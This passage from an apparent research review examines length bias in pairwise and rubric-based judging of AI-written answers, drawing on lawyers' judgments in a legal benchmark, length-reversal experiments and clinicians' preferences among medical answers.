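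The winner-longer share is therefore 0.993, compared with about 0.65 in LitBench and 0.70 in JudgeSense's source data before their designers balanced them. This makes the gold label almost impossible to separate from length. The lawyers' 66.9% shows that they didn't always pick the longer answer, but we can't tell from it whether they recognised better legal work or moderately preferred longer answers.

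This weakens the comparison with rubrics. Lawyers who see two answers side by side can easily notice which is longer, while lawyers using a rubric see one answer at a time and award points for specific items. Pairwise comparison could therefore match the intended order more often just because it gives length more influence.

Rubrics don't always prevent this. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models judging medical answers, compared answers to the same question that were evaluated by the same judge. On one set of questions, doubling an answer's length went with a rubric score 0.59 points higher and a rank 1.31 places better. These figures don't show whether the longer answers deserved their higher scores.

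The benchmark is also a poor way to choose a judge. In pairwise comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order 89.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 59.9%. Opus 4.8 may be better at judging legal work, or it may have a stronger preference for long answers or for the style of Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote them.

### Reversing the lengths

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers kept each excellent answer as it was and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new, longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent answer had w_E words and the weaker one w_B, the target for the new version was

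2w_E − w_B.

This keeps the difference in word count the same but makes the intermediate answer the longer one. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate answer would have about 3,000. The researchers gave the model the original prompt with the word target added, and accepted the first complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent answer.

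Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 pairs that they had judged before, now with the longer version of the weaker answer.

| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent answer preferred, original lengths | Excellent answer preferred, reversed lengths | Drop, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 points (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 points (4.3 to 33.8) |
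| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 points (11.3 to 41.1) |

After the change, the lawyers preferred the answer with the lower intended quality more often than not. Zou and colleagues measure length bias as the gap in accuracy between pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where it is worse. For the lawyers, this gap was 26.7 points.

The researchers divide the lawyers' original preference for the excellent answers into two parts. L is the part associated with length, and Q is everything else. They assume that reversing the lengths turns L from an advantage into an equal disadvantage and leaves Q unchanged:

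- with the original lengths, 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703
- with the reversed lengths, 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 0.267, so L is 13.3 percentage points. Adding them gives 1 + 2Q = 1.140, so Q is 7.0 points. L and Q add up to the original advantage of 20.3 points over chance, and about 66% of that advantage is associated with length.

The 95% confidence interval is 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q. Length clearly made a difference, but the evidence that the lawyers also recognised something besides length is much weaker. The intervals account for differences between the 12 lawyers but not for similarities between pairs from the same task, so they may be too narrow.

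At equal length, this model predicts that the lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57.0% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 300 pairs leave out comparisons between good and intermediate answers, and nobody scored the lengthened answers with a rubric. Still, most of the apparent advantage of pairwise comparison could come from length. Testing this would require using both methods on the same answers with reversed lengths.

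### How much depends on the symmetry assumption

The division into L and Q depends on the assumption that Q stays the same. The model had to write about three times as many words for a typical intermediate answer, and it could hardly do that without changing the content. It may have added useful analysis, or repetition and mistakes.

Suppose the new text improved the weaker answers enough that the excellent ones lost 10 points, apart from any effect of length. Reversing L would then account for only 16.7 points of the 26.7-point drop. If the new text instead made the weaker answers worse, enough that the excellent ones gained 10 points, reversing L would have to account for a drop of 36.7 points.

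| Effect of the rewriting on the weaker answers | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Better, costing the excellent answers 10 points | 8.3 points | 12.0 points |
| No change in quality | 13.3 points | 7.0 points |
| Worse, helping the excellent answers by 10 points | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |

The experiment also reverses the difference in words but not the ratio. In the example above, the excellent answer was originally twice as long as the other answer, while the new version of the other answer is only 1.5 times as long as the excellent one. If lawyers react to the ratio, length influenced them less after the reversal than before, and L is too low.

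Another model of the same data gives a slightly different result. If the lawyers chose by length alone in a fixed share of pairs, as in the example of the biased judge of creative writing, that share would be 26.7%. They would have judged 59.5% of the remaining pairs correctly, which would also be their expected accuracy at equal length.

### The size of the gap

If lawyers preferred longer answers, we might expect them to do so more often when the difference was large. The original comparisons show no clear sign of this:

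| Difference in length | Excellent or better answer chosen |
|---|---|
| 3–337 words | 64.0% |
| 337–595 words | 67.1% |
| 596–961 words | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 words | 65.7% |

"Better" here means the answer with the higher intended quality. A regression found no significant effect of the size of the length gap (p = 0.206). The researchers suggest that lawyers may respond more to which answer is longer than to how much longer it is.

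This result doesn't favour either explanation of the lawyers' choices. The largest gaps presumably include many comparisons between excellent and intermediate answers, where the difference in quality should also be largest. So if the lawyers were responding to quality, their accuracy should also have risen with the gap. Each percentage in the table has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Differences between tasks may also obscure an effect, since 500 extra words are more noticeable in a short email than in a long memo.

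### Length itself or better analysis

Lawyers may reward length itself. A long answer may look more thorough, and few people will check every paragraph in two minutes. Or the longer answers may have contained more of what a lawyer needs. The prompt for an excellent answer required completeness and attention to indirect consequences, which both take more words. If the second explanation is right, length is a by-product of quality, and part of L measures the lawyers' ability to recognise quality.

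The rubric scores provide some evidence on this. They come from lawyers who hadn't compared answers on the same task, since each lawyer used only one of the two methods per task. The criteria should also detect more thorough answers. Of 84 criteria in a sample of five rubrics, 67 concerned one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness.

The scores show only a slight advantage for the longer answers. When the researchers compared excellent and intermediate answers on each positive criterion, the two received equal points 75.4% of the time. The excellent answer received more in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. GPT-5.4's scores show one possible reason:

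| GPT-5.4's average points | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awarded | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Deducted | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

The excellent answers were about twice as long as the intermediate ones but earned only 10% more points for useful content. Larger deductions for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material cancelled that gain.

That doesn't settle the question, because the criteria were written in advance and may leave out good analysis that nobody expected. Lawyers also agreed only moderately when they scored the same answer with a rubric. But if the longer answers were much more complete, it is surprising that they scored hardly any higher on criteria that are mostly about completeness.

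The other checks on quality are weaker. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of creating the levels and judged that prompting produced realistic differences. GPT-5.4 preferred excellent answers to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs and good ones to intermediate ones in 67 of 100. Its prompt warned against rewarding verbosity, but it was still comparing answers of different lengths, so its verdicts raise the same problem as the lawyers'.

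### What padding and trimming do to an answer

As with the visa documents in the discussion of AlpacaEval, forcing equal length can hide a real advantage. How it does so depends on the method. Suppose a contract has six clauses that take effect when the company is sold. One answer explains all six in 900 words, and another explains three in 450. A designer could equalise them in several ways:

| Method | Result |
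|---|---|
| Trim the better answer to 450 words | It loses three clauses, or half the explanation of each |
| Pad the weaker answer with filler | It still covers three clauses, but now also wastes the reader's time |
| Have a model expand the weaker answer | It may now cover five or six clauses, so the difference in quality shrinks |
| Use only pairs that already have equal lengths | The set leaves out the typical case, in which covering more clauses takes more words |

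Trimming the longer answer removes length as a shortcut only if the deleted words were unnecessary. Here it would make the better answer worse, so a judge would be right to stop preferring it. If the shorter answer were padded with filler instead, a judge could reject it for being tedious without noticing the missing clauses.

Equal length also makes the remaining difference harder to measure. Based on JudgmentBench's figures, the excellent answers' advantage over chance would fall from 20.3 points to 7.0. Detecting the smaller advantage would take roughly eight times as many comparisons, which is expensive when the annotators are lawyers.

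*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids some of these problems by using school mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be a single number or a long explanation. Its aim is to keep reward models from preferring a wrong answer just because it is longer, not to make them indifferent to length in general. That is a good standard where correctness is easy to check, but a legal memo that leaves out three clauses is incomplete even if every sentence in it is correct.

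Padding and trimming are more useful as a pair of tests than as a way of equalising length. *Judging the Judges*, the 2026 study, uses both padded and shortened answers. A judge that responds only to length and one that responds to quality should both prefer the complete original to the shortened answer, but only the first should prefer the padded answer to the original. A judge that responds to neither has no preference for padding and picks the original over the shortened answer only half the time.

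The same tests would help explain the lawyers' choices. If the lawyers preferred an intermediate answer with added filler to the original, that would be good evidence that they reward length itself. If they preferred only versions with added analysis, the length component in JudgmentBench would largely reflect quality.

### Longer answers in medicine

Clinicians also seem to prefer longer answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons that more than 700 clinicians made between answers from 13 language models. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. The preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones, and the researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

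In about 5,200 comparisons, the same clinician had chosen between two answers and rated both. The published rates imply the following split:

| Rating of the preferred answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the rejected answer | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Equal | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

When clinicians rated the two answers differently on harmlessness, they preferred the safer one 93% of the time. The study's title is therefore too strong as a description of individual choices. The problem is that 46% of the choices went to an answer that was no safer than the other.

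These choices can still distort a ranking of models. Suppose model X gives a less safe answer than model Y in 10 of 100 cases and an equally safe one in the other 90. If clinicians choose Y in all 10 of those cases but choose X in 60 of the other 90 because its answers are clearer, X wins 60 to 40 even though its answers are never safer than Y's.

Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features predict the clinicians' choices, using a measure on which 0 means no predictive value. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551, and a group of "surface" features scored 0.588. The analysis doesn't show how much length contributed on its own, because the surface group combines length with the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. Completeness is hardly a surface feature in medicine, since a complete answer may mention a warning sign that a shorter one leaves out. All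 the features together scored only 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily.

The strongest figures against long answers are also hard to interpret. Clinicians gave a failing score for harmlessness to 49.7% of long answers and 22.6% of short ones. Long answers may be more common for difficult cases, which also had higher failure rates. Both figures are also higher than expected, since none of the 12 models in the main results fails on harmlessness more than 18.0% of the time. They probably come from a different selection of ratings or a different calculation.

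Comparing whole models doesn't resolve this. Across those 12 models, preference scores and failure rates for harmlessness correlate at about −0.06, although the paper's figure gives −0.61. Even an accurate correlation would be weak evidence, because the models answered different questions and some interpreted medical images much more often than others.

The clinicians' ratings are more direct evidence of quality than JudgmentBench's prompt levels, because they concern the answers the clinicians read. But they aren't fully independent of preference, since a clinician who likes an answer overall may also rate it as safer and more accurate. They also don't measure what happened to patients, as Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge. Having other clinicians rate each answer without seeing the alternative would separate the safety ratings from the choice between answers.
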